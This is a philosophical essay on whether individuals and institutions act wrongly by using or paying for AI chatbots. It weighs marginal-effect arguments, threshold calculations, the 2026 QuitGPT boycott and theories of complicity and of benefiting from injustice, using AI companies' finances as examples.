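Someone who is uneasy about how a company made its chatbot can tell herself that the company would have made it without her. This is plainly true of the model a new customer uses today, because the company finished training it before she signed up. It is probably true of the next model too, since a company with hundreds of millions of users won't change its plans when one of them leaves. If her use adds nothing to the harm, she seems to have no reason to give up the benefit.

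Her excuse depends on the *marginal effect* of her use, meaning the change in total harm or good that one more use or user causes. Philosophers have long disagreed about acts that seem to have no marginal effect even though everyone's acts together do great harm. Most of their examples concern driving or eating meat, but the arguments also apply to chatbots.

### Torturers, drivers and chickens

Derek Parfit described the best-known case in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button once, which increases the current to all of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. After the thousandth press, all the victims are in agony, but none of them would have felt a difference if any one torturer had not pressed his button. Parfit thought all the torturers act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people. De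 Fine Licht considers applying this to universities, whose individual energy use may be trivial while their combined use is not.

Parfit's case shows that "nobody would notice" isn't always a good excuse, but it doesn't show that everyone who adds a little to a harm acts wrongly. The torturers' buttons only cause pain, whereas the nurse's translation helps her patient.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reached a more comfortable conclusion in his 2005 essay "It's Not My Fault". He asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He accepts that climate change is a grave threat, but he tests a long list of moral principles and finds none that condemns the drive. He argues that the climate would change in the same way if he stayed at home, and he compares his exhaust to a quart of water poured into a river that heavy rain is about to flood. He thinks his duty is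 to press the government for better laws, and that he may enjoy his drive in the meantime. The reformers take roughly the same position on using chatbots.

In his 2011 paper "Do I Make a Difference?", Shelly Kagan argues that acts cannot do harm together unless at least one of them makes a difference. He reasons that if a thousand presses of a button leave a victim feeling worse, at least one press must have made the victim feel worse, though nobody knows which. Otherwise the victim would feel the same after the last press as before the first. Julia Nefsky replied that pain may be more like baldness, since a man who loses all his hair becomes bald even though losing one hair never makes someone bald.

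Kagan's argument is stronger for goods that sellers order in batches. Suppose a butcher sells chickens singly but orders them in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 buys the last chicken in the crate, which leads him to order 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many are left has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the deaths of 25 chickens. On average, that is as bad as certainly causing the death of one.

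### The threshold calculation

AI companies also grow in steps, because nobody can build a ten-thousandth of a data centre when one person subscribes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company expands once for every 10,000 new subscribers and that each expansion causes 10,000 tonnes of carbon emissions. Someone who doesn't know how close the company is to its next expansion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering it:

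expected harm = chance of triggering an expansion × harm of the expansion

expected harm = 1/10,000 × 10,000 tonnes = 1 tonne

If all 10,000 subscribers divide the emissions equally, each one's share is also one tonne, so her expected effect equals the average effect. She is right that her subscription will almost certainly change nothing, but we don't call running a red light on a quiet road harmless, even though the driver will almost certainly hit nobody. Her expected effect is the same if the company expands in larger steps. If it expands once per 100,000 subscribers, she is ten times less likely to trigger an expansion, but that expansion does ten times as much damage.

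John Broome reasons similarly about emissions in *Climate Matters* (2012). He estimates that one person's lifetime emissions in a rich country can be expected to take about six months of healthy life from other people. He concludes that people should cut their emissions or offset them.

The calculation assumes that the subscriber is equally likely to be any one of the 10,000, and that the company wouldn't have expanded without them. Mark Budolfson argued in a 2019 paper that real supply chains are rarely like this. He imagines a man who prints far more paper T-shirts each month than he has ever sold, because they cost him almost nothing. He would print more only if his sales rose far above their usual range. Someone buying one shirt can be almost certain that sales are nowhere near that point, so her expected effect is much smaller than the average. Budolfson thinks the meat trade has similar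 slack, because shops and wholesalers absorb small changes in sales before any farmer notices.

The table adds slack to the invented AI company.

| How the company decides | Chance that one subscriber triggers an expansion | Expected emissions |
|---|---|---|
| It expands once per 10,000 subscribers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 tonne |
| It would make nine in ten of these expansions anyway, to keep up with rivals | 1 in 100,000 | 100 kg |
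| It has room for many more subscribers than it expects | 1 in 10 million | 1 kg |

If one customer leaves, a company can also cut its price or loosen its usage limits, and other people then use some of the capacity she gave up.

But not every customer can appeal to slack, because if a million customers leaving would make the company build less, some of those departures must matter. One customer can discount her effect only if she has reason to think the company is far from its next decision. If she knew it was a few subscribers short of expanding, her expected effect would be larger than average.

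A company in a fast-growing industry is rarely far from the threshold for its next expansion. Even if it would have built the new capacity without a particular user, it would often have built it slightly later. Suppose 10,000 people join every day. A new user then brings the next expansion forward by about nine seconds. She also brings forward every later expansion for as long as she stays, which adds up to one person's share of the capacity.

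Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much slack a real AI company has. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company bought computing capacity under short-term contracts, although this cost much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. A company with many idle chips would have little reason to do that, so Anthropic's purchases probably followed demand fairly closely. But it had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and it will presumably pay for much of that whether or not a particular customer stays. Slack therefore seems small for the capacity a company rents this month and large for the data centres it has already ordered.

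### Helping without making the difference

Nefsky thinks the whole dispute relies on too narrow an idea of what an act can do. In a 2017 paper, "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference", she argues that a person can help to bring about a result that would have happened anyway. When a candidate wins an election by a thousand votes, no single voter makes the difference, but each of the winner's voters helps. For Nefsky, an act can help as long as, at the time, the result might still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way.

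By this standard, a subscriber doesn't help bring about a data centre that the company will certainly build. She may help bring about a later one that could still go unbuilt if there are too few customers. Similarly, someone who cancels may help a boycott succeed, because it could fail if too few people join.

Nefsky's account gives both of them a pro tanto reason that doesn't depend on being the ten-thousandth customer, but it doesn't establish how strong that reason is. Kagan and Broome can compare a tonne of emissions with the good of a translation, whereas a nurse who accepts Nefsky's account still doesn't know whether her reason outweighs her patient's need.

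### One university and its example

De Fine Licht knows these arguments but still thinks a single university has almost no effect. Companies build general-purpose models for everyone, so they won't train fewer if one university restricts its students' use. He grants that the case would be stronger if every university trained its own model. He says much the same about the minerals in the hardware. Water may be an exception, he thinks, because individual students' use might affect how much a data centre consumes.

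He thinks Broome's approach changes little, partly because it assumes that the probability of harm is high enough to justify intervention. But the approach doesn't need a high probability. A 1 in 10,000 chance of harm counts for as much as a certain harm one ten-thousandth the size. He gives a better reason when he says that the link between students' use and environmental damage is less clear than the link between emissions and warming, which amounts to saying that there is a lot of slack.

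That could be true for one student but false for a university. California State University buys ChatGPT for more than 500,000 people. If OpenAI expanded once per 10,000 users, a customer of that size would account for 50 expansions, and its effect would hardly depend on chance. To show that even a purchase this large has no effect, de Fine Licht would need evidence that AI companies ignore changes in demand on that scale.

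De Fine Licht also discusses the worry that use spreads by example. If one university lets students use generative AI freely, others may follow to stay competitive. The first university's graduates may also take an uncritical enthusiasm for the tools into their jobs, until nobody questions them. He replies that other universities might copy MIT or Harvard but would be unlikely to copy a less prestigious one. He admits that famous universities may therefore have stricter duties, though he thinks it unclear what these are. Universities can also, in his view, teach students to be critical and work to reduce the harms themselves.

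Teaching could help, but only if the university provides it. De Fine Licht's point about prestige is stronger, because most institutions, like most people, have few imitators. Suppose every two new users lead, on average, one other person to start who otherwise wouldn't have. Counting the original user, each new user then accounts for 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 users, so influence only doubles the user's effect. If each user brought in 0.9 others, the effect would be ten times what it would be without any influence, but few people are that persuasive, and colleagues who were about to start anyway don't count. Refusal can also spread by example, and the same calculation applies to it.

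### Whether customers or investors pay for the industry

Some critics care less about emissions than about what a subscription pays for. The computer scientist William Bowman thinks that the AI industry does harm by taking power away from workers, and that people ought to deny it power. But in *Against Vibes Part 2* (March 2026), he argues that its power comes from an "ungodly amount of investor money and debt", and hardly at all from its small revenue. If everyone on Earth stopped using the models, he writes, the industry would be as powerful as it is now. It might even be better off, because most subscriptions appear to cost it more than they bring in.

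Bowman needs a subscription to have no effect at all, because he rejects weighing harms against benefits and says that if an action causes harm, "no matter how small, I consider that unethical". Unlike Bowman, someone who does weigh them could admit that her $20 a month helps the company slightly and decide that the help she gets is worth it.

Anthropic's later results count against him. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion that quarter, so customers' payments covered about 97% of them. The company had made an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value, so it doesn't mean that investors were subsidizing customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had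 raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it.

Bowman's description better fits Anthropic in 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of this. It may also fit some other companies. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is about 13 times what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, so it still needs investors to believe in its future. They believe in it because they expect customers to pay. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) relays a report that the company's first public sale of shares could raise $100 billion or more. A subscriber therefore helps the company both by paying it and by adding to the figures that attract investors.

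One person's help is still tiny. At $20 a month, she contributes about one part in 280 million of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. Large customers matter more, and according to Rijo, over 11,900 of them brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026. Most people who use Claude at such a firm don't decide whether the firm pays for it. But an employee who talks her employer out of a contract worth $1 million a year withholds as much money as about 4,200 people who cancel $20-a-month subscriptions.

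### Using a chatbot for free

Someone who uses a chatbot without paying seems to avoid the problem. Bowman has spent about $10 on generative models, for experiments, and otherwise uses local models or paid versions that his university gives him at no charge. He says this "marginally costs the industry money", which he counts as a small bonus. That depends on the contract, since a university that pays a fee for each account has already paid for his.

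A user who pays nothing costs the company money, because it has to run the chips that answer her, but the company also gains from having her as a user. Under a forum post titled *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a commenter without a subscription asked whether he should quit ChatGPT in protest. If he did, OpenAI would save computing power, but its investors might lose some confidence, and he wondered which effect would be larger.

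Nobody outside the company can say precisely whether a given user helps or burdens it, and the answer probably varies by user. Someone who asks for long videos every day and never pays is likely to be a burden, while someone who tries the free version, comes to depend on it and then asks her employer for licences is valuable. In a later addition to his post, Bowman accepts that usage figures may support continued investment, calling this "a pretty compelling argument". If so, even free use may be wrong by his own strict standard.

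Using a free service heavily to cost the company money is a poor form of protest. The extra requests use electricity and water, so some of the harm meant for the company falls on other people.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

One person's choice has little effect, so campaigners try to get many people to act together. The largest attempt in 2026 was QuitGPT, which asks people to cancel ChatGPT. Its organisers objected to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports a second grievance, that the US immigration enforcement agency was screening job applicants with a system built on an OpenAI model. About 17,000 people had signed pledges at that point.

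The campaign grew after 28 February, when OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that Anthropic had declined. By 2 March, QuitGPT claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* put the claim at 2.5 million, compared with more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. These totals include people who only shared a post or pledged to stop.

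The organisers gave a more useful figure in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They said 4.5 million people had joined and estimated that the campaign had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org did not verify either figure. At $20 a month, 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year. The organisers also claimed to have cut the company's market value by $1.5 billion, but its shares weren't publicly traded, so there was no market price to check this against.

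App data show a sharp reaction that had little effect on total use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, found that Americans removed the app at nearly four times the previous day's rate on the Saturday of the announcement. One-star reviews rose by 775%. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Yet ChatGPT's app had only about 2% fewer daily US users than a week earlier, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. According to techyes' *Openai chatgpt downloads slow down ipo*, ChatGPT had 78% more monthly users in April than a year before, compared with year-over-year growth of 168% in January. The boycott may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may better rivals and the difficulty of sustaining such fast growth.

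The clearest result was political. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said he would amend the contract to rule out spying on Americans at home. The amendment would partly meet one of QuitGPT's demands, that OpenAI refuse to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The campaign also wants OpenAI's executives to stop giving money to Trump and to the industry's political funds. Nobody can say how much the cancellations contributed to Altman's retreat, since staff and journalists were criticising him at the same time. But bad publicity seems to have achieved more than the lost fees could have. Bowman expects boycotts to work this way, by starting conversations and changing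 minds.

QuitGPT's organisers credit their growth to a principle of the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. A Guardian opinion piece, excerpted in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT*, compares cancelling ChatGPT to buying a different brand of coffee. The comparison explains both the campaign's appeal and its limits. People who move from ChatGPT to Claude take money away from a company whose politics they dislike, as intended. They don't reduce the electricity that chatbots use, and they don't help writers or data workers unless the new company treats those people better. The organisers say they are not against AI.

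### Refusing to fund a dangerous race

Switching companies doesn't help someone who thinks they are all building something dangerous. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, calls for people to stop using generative AI altogether. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, and who says the company has no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Marcus does not expect extinction himself, but he fears catastrophes such as engineered diseases, wars started or worsened by false information, and attacks on vital infrastructure. He thinks the models are dangerous because they are unreliable rather than too clever, and that companies keep giving them more power to act. He wants a pause until developers can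 make the models trustworthy, and he sees a boycott as a last resort because he has lost faith in the government.

Customers' money does support the work that worries Mowshowitz. By his reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI help build its own successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone.

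The threshold calculation gives a surprising result here because the possible harm is so large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company spends $300 billion developing a model that has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in which 100 million people die, which is an expected loss of a million lives. A customer who pays $20 a month for five years contributes $1,200, or one part in 250 million. If the risk rises in proportion to the money, her share is 1/250 of a death, and few people would accept a 1 in 250 chance of killing a stranger in return for help with their emails.

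Slack matters even more here than it does for emissions. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate. If a cancelled subscription slowed the company by only a thousandth of its proportional share, the customer's expected effect would fall to 1 in 250,000. And if a less careful rival took the business, cancelling could increase the danger. A customer who believes that the company she pays is safer than its rivals could use the same arithmetic to defend paying it.

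Marcus considers one version of this objection, that China would carry on while American companies slowed down. He answers that it is time to make a deal with China. But only governments can make such a deal, and he says he no longer trusts his own to act. His boycott would therefore have to frighten politicians as well as investors, which would take a great many people. They would also have to give up more than QuitGPT's supporters do, because they would stop using the tools instead of just changing supplier.

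## Whether taking part can be wrong even if it changes nothing

Suppose an AI company is so large and rich that one more subscription changes nothing it does. A subscriber might still act wrongly by taking part in what the company does, by benefiting from it, or by failing to live by her own values. Each of these objections rests on a different argument, and one can apply to a user even if the others don't.

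### Joining in a wrong

During the Second World War, 1,000 Allied aircraft firebombed Dresden and killed tens of thousands of civilians. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine describes the philosopher Kutz's discussion of the raid. About 8,000 men flew in the planes, and the death toll would have been the same with 999 planes. Each man could truthfully say that he made no difference and had no control over the result. Yet Levine thinks there would be something morally wrong with a crewman who therefore didn't care what had happened.

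In his book *Complicity* (2000), Kutz argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. He calls this the Complicity Principle. It describes a different kind of accountability from the one most people assume, which requires that a person made a difference to the harm and could have controlled it.

In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer (2018) explains what Kutz means by taking part. If one friend brings wine to a picnic and another brings cheese, each acts so that they can have a picnic together, and afterwards each can say "we had a picnic". Similarly, each crewman did his job so that the group would bomb the city, and he can't disown what the group did.

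Kutz also applies the principle to people who would rather not see themselves as taking part. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company puts some of them in land mines. Another is Miriam, a pacifist who works on military-funded research in a university lab and says that she only works in the lab. Kutz thinks both are complicit, because their work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer objects that he relies too much on psychology, since some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would ask instead whether a person's account of their job fits the organisation's aims and rules.

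An engineer at an AI company resembles these two, but a subscriber doesn't. She doesn't work there, and her wish to have a letter translated can be fully explained without mentioning the company's plans. Kutz does consider customers. According to the blogger georgia15, one of the examples that open his book is buying a table made of wood from a ruined rainforest. But it isn't obvious that someone who buys such a table has taken part in the logging.

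Lawson (2013) would extend the principle from people who intentionally take part to people who knowingly do so. That removes one of the subscriber's excuses, since she may well know how the company made its model. It is still unclear whether buying something counts as taking part in making it. We don't normally say that a baker's customers bake the bread with him. A user who rates replies to improve the next model comes closer to taking part, because she is helping to make that model. Investors come closer still, and Levine thinks someone who chooses to buy shares in a company has to answer for its negligence.

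De Fine Licht objects instead that the Complicity Principle counts against AI only if all AI systems inherently involve exploitation or environmental damage, and he points out that companies could treat workers fairly. But complicity depends on what the company is doing now, just as a crewman can't excuse himself by saying that air forces needn't bomb cities.

### How complicit a subscriber is

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a more detailed test in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their test doesn't require the person to join in the wrong or share its purpose. According to reading notes by georgia15, they think contributing knowingly is enough. But the contribution must cause some of the wrong, or at least have been able to. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, they suggest that someone who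 pardons a wrong wholly in the past may not be complicit in it. If using a chatbot could never affect anything the company does, then the user isn't complicit on their account, though she might be at fault in another way.

Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes their test as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery but isn't responsible for doing so, so both halves are zero. The table applies each factor to someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and has read about the complaints against its maker.

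| Factor | Question | Result for the subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | How bad is the company's wrong? | Serious for the worst data work, disputed for copying |
| Voluntariness | Is she free not to pay? | Yes for private use, less so if her job depends on it |
| Knowledge of contribution | Does she know that her money helps? | Yes, or she easily could |
| Knowledge of wrongness | Does she know that the company does wrong? | Partly, since she knows the complaints but people dispute some of them |
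| Centrality | How much does the wrong depend on her? | Hardly at all |
| Proximity | How close is her act to the wrong? | Distant |
| Reversibility | Can she take her help back? | She can cancel, but not recover past fees |
| Timing | Does her help come before the wrong? | No for the present model, yes for the next |
| Planning role | Did she help to plan it? | No |
| Responsiveness | How far does she adopt the company's plan? | She only accepts its terms of service |
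| Shared purpose | Does she want the wrong done? | Normally not |

Voluntariness varies most from user to user. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) argues that companies have users "over a barrel", because workers who opt out find it hard to stay competitive. That pressure lessens a user's responsibility but rarely removes it, since the risk of falling behind at work is much less coercive than a threat of violence. When assessing knowledge, Lepora and Goodin also count what a person could and should have found out, so a subscriber can't reduce her responsibility by refusing to read the news.

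A subscriber's contribution is tiny but may not be zero. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution potentially essential if the wrong would have needed it in some possible course of events. Reagle's example is a second assassin who waits in case the first one misses. A subscriber who might be the ten-thousandth customer, and so trigger an expansion, is in a similar position. Her fee also passes through the AI company, and often a contractor, before it affects anyone who labels data, and this distance from the wrong counts in her favour. De Fine Licht adds that a tool built on someone else's open-weight model is a further step removed, which on some theories reduces the taint.

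Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that a subscriber's responsibility is 0.8, the badness of the wrong 0.7, her contribution 0.001 and her shared purpose 0. Her blame is then 0.00056. A manager who buys licences for a whole university might score 0.05 for contribution, which makes his blame 0.028, or 50 times hers. Because the formula multiplies contribution by responsibility and badness, a tiny contribution means very little blame unless the wrong is enormous, as it would be if the company were risking a catastrophe. But the second half of the formula, which covers shared purpose, doesn't include contribution. A subscriber who is glad that companies take artists' work without paying therefore deserves more blame than she would for her $20 alone.

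Under Lepora and Goodin's test, blame is only pro tanto, meaning that a good enough reason can outweigh it. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the test to doctors at a fertility clinic that pushes costly extra treatments without good evidence that they work. The doctors didn't choose this policy, but the clinic can't provide most of the treatments without them. Stanbury and colleagues conclude that these doctors are complicit and have a duty to respond. They could challenge the policy, reduce their part in it, or at least admit their part and justify it.

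A subscriber matters far less to the company than these doctors do to the clinic, so she owes a smaller response of the same kind. The nurse who uses a chatbot because she has no interpreter can easily justify her part. Reagle notes that Lepora and Goodin would still say she contributes to a wrong. They say the same of aid workers who supply a warlord because people would otherwise starve, even if supplying him is right.

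### Profiting from a wrong

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home contributes almost nothing to its developer. But if the developer wronged writers, she still benefits from that wrong. In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt argues that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice just because they gained from it, even if they never chose to.

Butt adapts an example from Robert Fullinwider. Your neighbour pays £500 to have his driveway resurfaced, but his enemy swaps the instructions and the builders resurface yours instead. The enemy can't be found. Fullinwider thinks you owe your neighbour nothing, because you didn't ask for the new surface. Butt replies that if you would happily have paid £200 for it, you can give your neighbour £200 and be no worse off than before. He writes that "the refusal undermines the condemnation" if you call the swap unjust but won't help to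 undo it because you gained from it.

For Butt, then, the duty is to compensate the victims, up to the amount one has gained. If a chatbot is worth $35 a month to a woman who pays $20 for it, he could ask no more of her than the $15 difference. He could probably ask less, since part of her gain comes from chips, software and text that people gave willingly.

Butt also thinks wrongdoers should generally pay before anyone else does. Unlike the neighbour's enemy, who has vanished, AI companies are easy to find and have plenty of money, but they may still refuse to pay. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) predicts that people whose work went into the models will have to force the companies to pay more than token amounts. If nobody succeeds, then on Butt's argument some of the duty falls to users, who have no obvious way to find the writers. *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing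 of Others* (2014) considers public funds as one way to make up what beneficiaries can't return.

In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens argue that someone who innocently benefits from a wrong has a duty to the victim only if she *sustains* the harm by receiving and keeping the benefit. For example, if Susan innocently receives a stolen car as a gift, she has to return it, because the owner goes without his car for as long as she keeps it. But if two people meet while taking refuge from a terrorist's bomb in the same café and start a profitable business, they owe the injured nothing special.

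They say a person can do this by holding something that the victim has a claim to, like the car, or by gaining from a practice that violates the victim's claims. In either case, her duty ends once somebody has fully compensated the victim.

The car is a poor comparison, because a novelist couldn't claim back a chatbot's advice about a boiler. Barry and Wiens also discuss a closer case, the philosopher Thomas Pogge's example of clothes from sweatshops. They argue that even shoppers who don't know about the conditions gain from a labour system that violates the workers' claims, and that these shoppers sustain the harm unless they compensate the workers or push for reform. The same reasoning would apply to chatbot users and badly paid data workers, and also to writers if they have a claim to be asked before companies use their work. A user could then meet her duty by pushing for reform while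 still using the chatbot.

But Barry and Wiens are stricter with people who know about the wrong before they accept the benefit. Suppose a man learns that his firm is about to promote him through a process that discriminates against women. They think he should turn the promotion down, even if doing so significantly sets back his career and another man gets the job instead. Most people who follow the news about AI are more like him than like Susan. If the comparison holds, they have a reason to refuse generative AI even if refusing changes nothing.

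I would not be surprised if a reader found this persuasive for the promotion and much less so for the chatbot.

The man would occupy a post that a woman might have won in a fair process, whereas a chatbot user takes nothing that a writer could otherwise have. If the user refuses the chatbot, the writer's claim remains just as unresolved, so it is hard to see how using it sustains the harm. Barry and Wiens also doubt that anyone must give up a very large benefit to avoid sustaining a very minor harm.

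*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (2017) suggests that beneficiaries also have a reason to help victims because doing so may defeat the wrongdoer's plan. This reason applies better to AI companies than to most thieves, because the companies' plan works only if people use what they made. But one user's refusal does very little to defeat the plan.

### Living by one's values

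The philosopher Travis Rieder starts from the feeling that one person can do nothing about the world's largest problems. He describes being torn between purity, which means withdrawing from anything harmful, and nihilism, the thought that nothing he does matters. JMU's *Inaugural Elev8 Ethics speaker navigates 'catastrophe ethics'* (2024) reports his warning that trying to live purely can end in nihilism.

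His book *Catastrophe Ethics* looks for a position between the two. In an extract from Duckworth Books, he says that part of ethics is deciding which good and bad systems to take part in. In his view, a person may do some bad things and decline to do some good ones, but she should be able to justify how she divides her efforts.

Greg Wilson, a programmer, applies this to AI in *Rainy Day Thoughts on AI*. He thinks that AI is useful and that companies built it on theft, and he complains that each side of the debate will admit only one of these. Some people told him that one person's refusal makes no difference. He answers, citing Rieder, that nobody has to do everything all the time, but that this doesn't excuse doing nothing.

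Even so, Wilson doesn't conclude that he should refuse. He doesn't expect people to give up AI, just as he doesn't expect them to give up smoking, and says that refusing would feel "righteous but ineffective". He also considers promoting more ethical versions of the technology and campaigning to make companies legally liable, but he doesn't know what he could contribute to such a campaign.

Bowman thinks a subscription gives the industry no power, yet he largely refuses to pay for one because he considers it an important line to draw. Integrity can explain his refusal even though an argument from effects can't. Similarly, a pacifist may turn down a job at an arms factory, even though someone else will take it the next day, because making weapons would violate the convictions central to his life.

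Integrity gives Bowman a good reason, but it doesn't give everyone the same one. A woman who spends her evenings campaigning for prisoners might use a chatbot to write her letters and justify that in Rieder's terms. Integrity also isn't enough to make a choice right. A nurse who refused to use a chatbot, and so sent a patient home confused about his pills, would be putting her principles ahead of someone she has a duty to help.

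### Stolen goods, abusive research and phones

People on both sides compare using generative AI to more familiar cases. These cases support different conclusions because they differ in whether the wrong is finished or continuing, whether the victims object, and whether payment rewards the wrongdoer.

| Case | Is the wrong finished? | Do the victims object? | Does payment reward the wrongdoer? |
|---|---|---|---|
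| Knowingly buying stolen goods | No, the owner is still without them | Yes, the owner wants them back | Yes |
| Using medical data from past abuse | Yes | Many are dead, and survivors may disagree | Usually not |
| Buying a phone that exploited workers helped to make | No, production goes on | They object to their conditions, not necessarily to the sale | Yes, through the manufacturer |
| Paying for a chatbot | Yes for the present model, probably not for the next | Many do | Yes |
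| Running an old open-weight model for free | Yes for that model | Many do | Hardly |

Someone who knowingly buys a stolen bicycle keeps it from its owner, pays the thief, and encourages him to steal another. A chatbot subscriber also rewards a company that, according to its critics, took books it had no right to take. But the writers still have their books, and the subscriber has nothing to return. Whether copying the books was theft is a separate dispute.

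Barry and Wiens allow that Susan may owe less if she innocently planned her life around the car, but not if she suspected where it came from. By the same reasoning, someone who builds a business around a chatbot after reading the complaints can't later excuse keeping it by saying that giving it up would ruin her.

Nazi doctors at Dachau put prisoners in freezing water to study hypothermia, and doctors have since argued over whether anyone should use the results. The experiments are over, so refusing to use the results can't help the prisoners. Using them doesn't pay the men who ran the experiments, either. If the data were reliable and could save a patient, it would be strange to say that the patient's life counted for less because of how the data were obtained. Philosophy, et cetera's *Discounting Illicit Benefits* makes a similar point about a wrongful killing meant to save five people.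 Once the killer has acted, it matters just as much whether the five survive.

This is a good defence for someone who runs an old open-weight model for free. It is weaker for a subscriber, whose money goes to a company that is still training new models. Doctors who used the Dachau data while paying the laboratory to continue its experiments would not have this defence.

Many of the people whose work trained the models are also alive to say what they want. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), every creative worker interviewed wanted payment if their work trained a model. Some didn't want credit, because they couldn't control what users would make. Some felt differently about personal projects than about work for an employer, so payment might not settle the matter for personal projects. These are objections to what companies do, and a writer can hold them without thinking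 that a nurse wrongs her by using a chatbot.

Buying a phone is the closest comparison for the complaint about data work. In both cases the exploitation is ongoing, customers' money supports it, and the workers may want better pay more than they want customers to leave. The comparison fits the complaint about training material less well, because miners know they are digging for cobalt, while most writers didn't know they were helping to make a chatbot.

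### Computers, phones and the charge of hypocrisy

De Fine Licht argues against banning AI by comparing it to other electronics. The materials in a university's computers and servers often come from places where mining damages the land and exploits workers. If such wrongs oblige a university to ban generative AI, he argues, they oblige it to ban computers too. A university could hardly teach or do research without computers, so he thinks something must be wrong with the reasoning. Phones raise the same problem, and in The Hastings Center's *Catastrophe Ethics and Charitable Giving*, Rieder says that our electronics probably depend on modern slavery.

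The philosopher Michael LaBossiere accepts the conclusion that de Fine Licht finds absurd. He puts AI images in the Dungeons & Dragons products he sells and says he is wrong to do so. His principle is that it is wrong to knowingly do business with a company that steals, and he grants for the sake of argument that training on images without permission is theft. But many American employers cheat their workers out of wages, and Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission, so he concludes that nearly everyone who buys things breaks the principle. He thinks his critics are right about him, so he doesn't tell them to be quiet.

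LaBossiere's admission that he doesn't live by the principle doesn't count against it, just as a smoker can be right to tell his son not to smoke. He isn't much of a hypocrite either, because he doesn't pretend otherwise. But the principle is too broad. If almost every purchase is wrong, knowing that a purchase is wrong doesn't help anyone choose. LaBossiere himself makes finer distinctions, since he won't do business with Wells Fargo. A better principle is that a company's theft gives its customers a reason, though not always a decisive one, to go elsewhere, and that this reason is stronger when the theft is worse and going elsewhere is easier.

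Bowman more pointedly accuses some critics of hypocrisy, finding it strange that people who watch pirated films complain that AI companies stole copyrighted work. Some critics may be inconsistent, but that doesn't answer the objection of a novelist who has never pirated anything. The scale is also different. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* observes that people have always profited from shared culture, for instance by filming Sherlock Holmes, but that only AI lets them do it on an industrial scale, with no semblance of consent.

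Critics can reply to de Fine Licht that computers are necessary and chatbots aren't. Universities taught well without chatbots until a few years ago, but few could now run without computers. This is a good reply where a chatbot is only a convenience. It is weaker for an employee whose boss insists on one, and it doesn't apply to the nurse. De Fine Licht also fears that a ban would put students at a disadvantage, especially the most vulnerable. Critics who rely on this reply should also be willing to keep their old phones, because necessity justifies owning a phone but not replacing it every year.

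Critics can also say, correctly, that some wrongs are worse than others, but this may not help them. If Rieder is right about slavery in electronics, many people would think buying a new phone is worse than buying a chatbot subscription. A critic who treats AI as the more serious case needs evidence about how many people each industry harms and how badly.

The most successful reply is that an unavoidable wrong doesn't justify an avoidable one. If driving does harm, having to drive to work doesn't make it acceptable to drive around for fun. LaBossiere agrees that people can draw lines even though nobody can avoid every wrong. This answers anyone who tells a critic to give up her phone before she complains about AI. But it doesn't show that AI is where she should draw the line, since she could also eat less meat or fly less.

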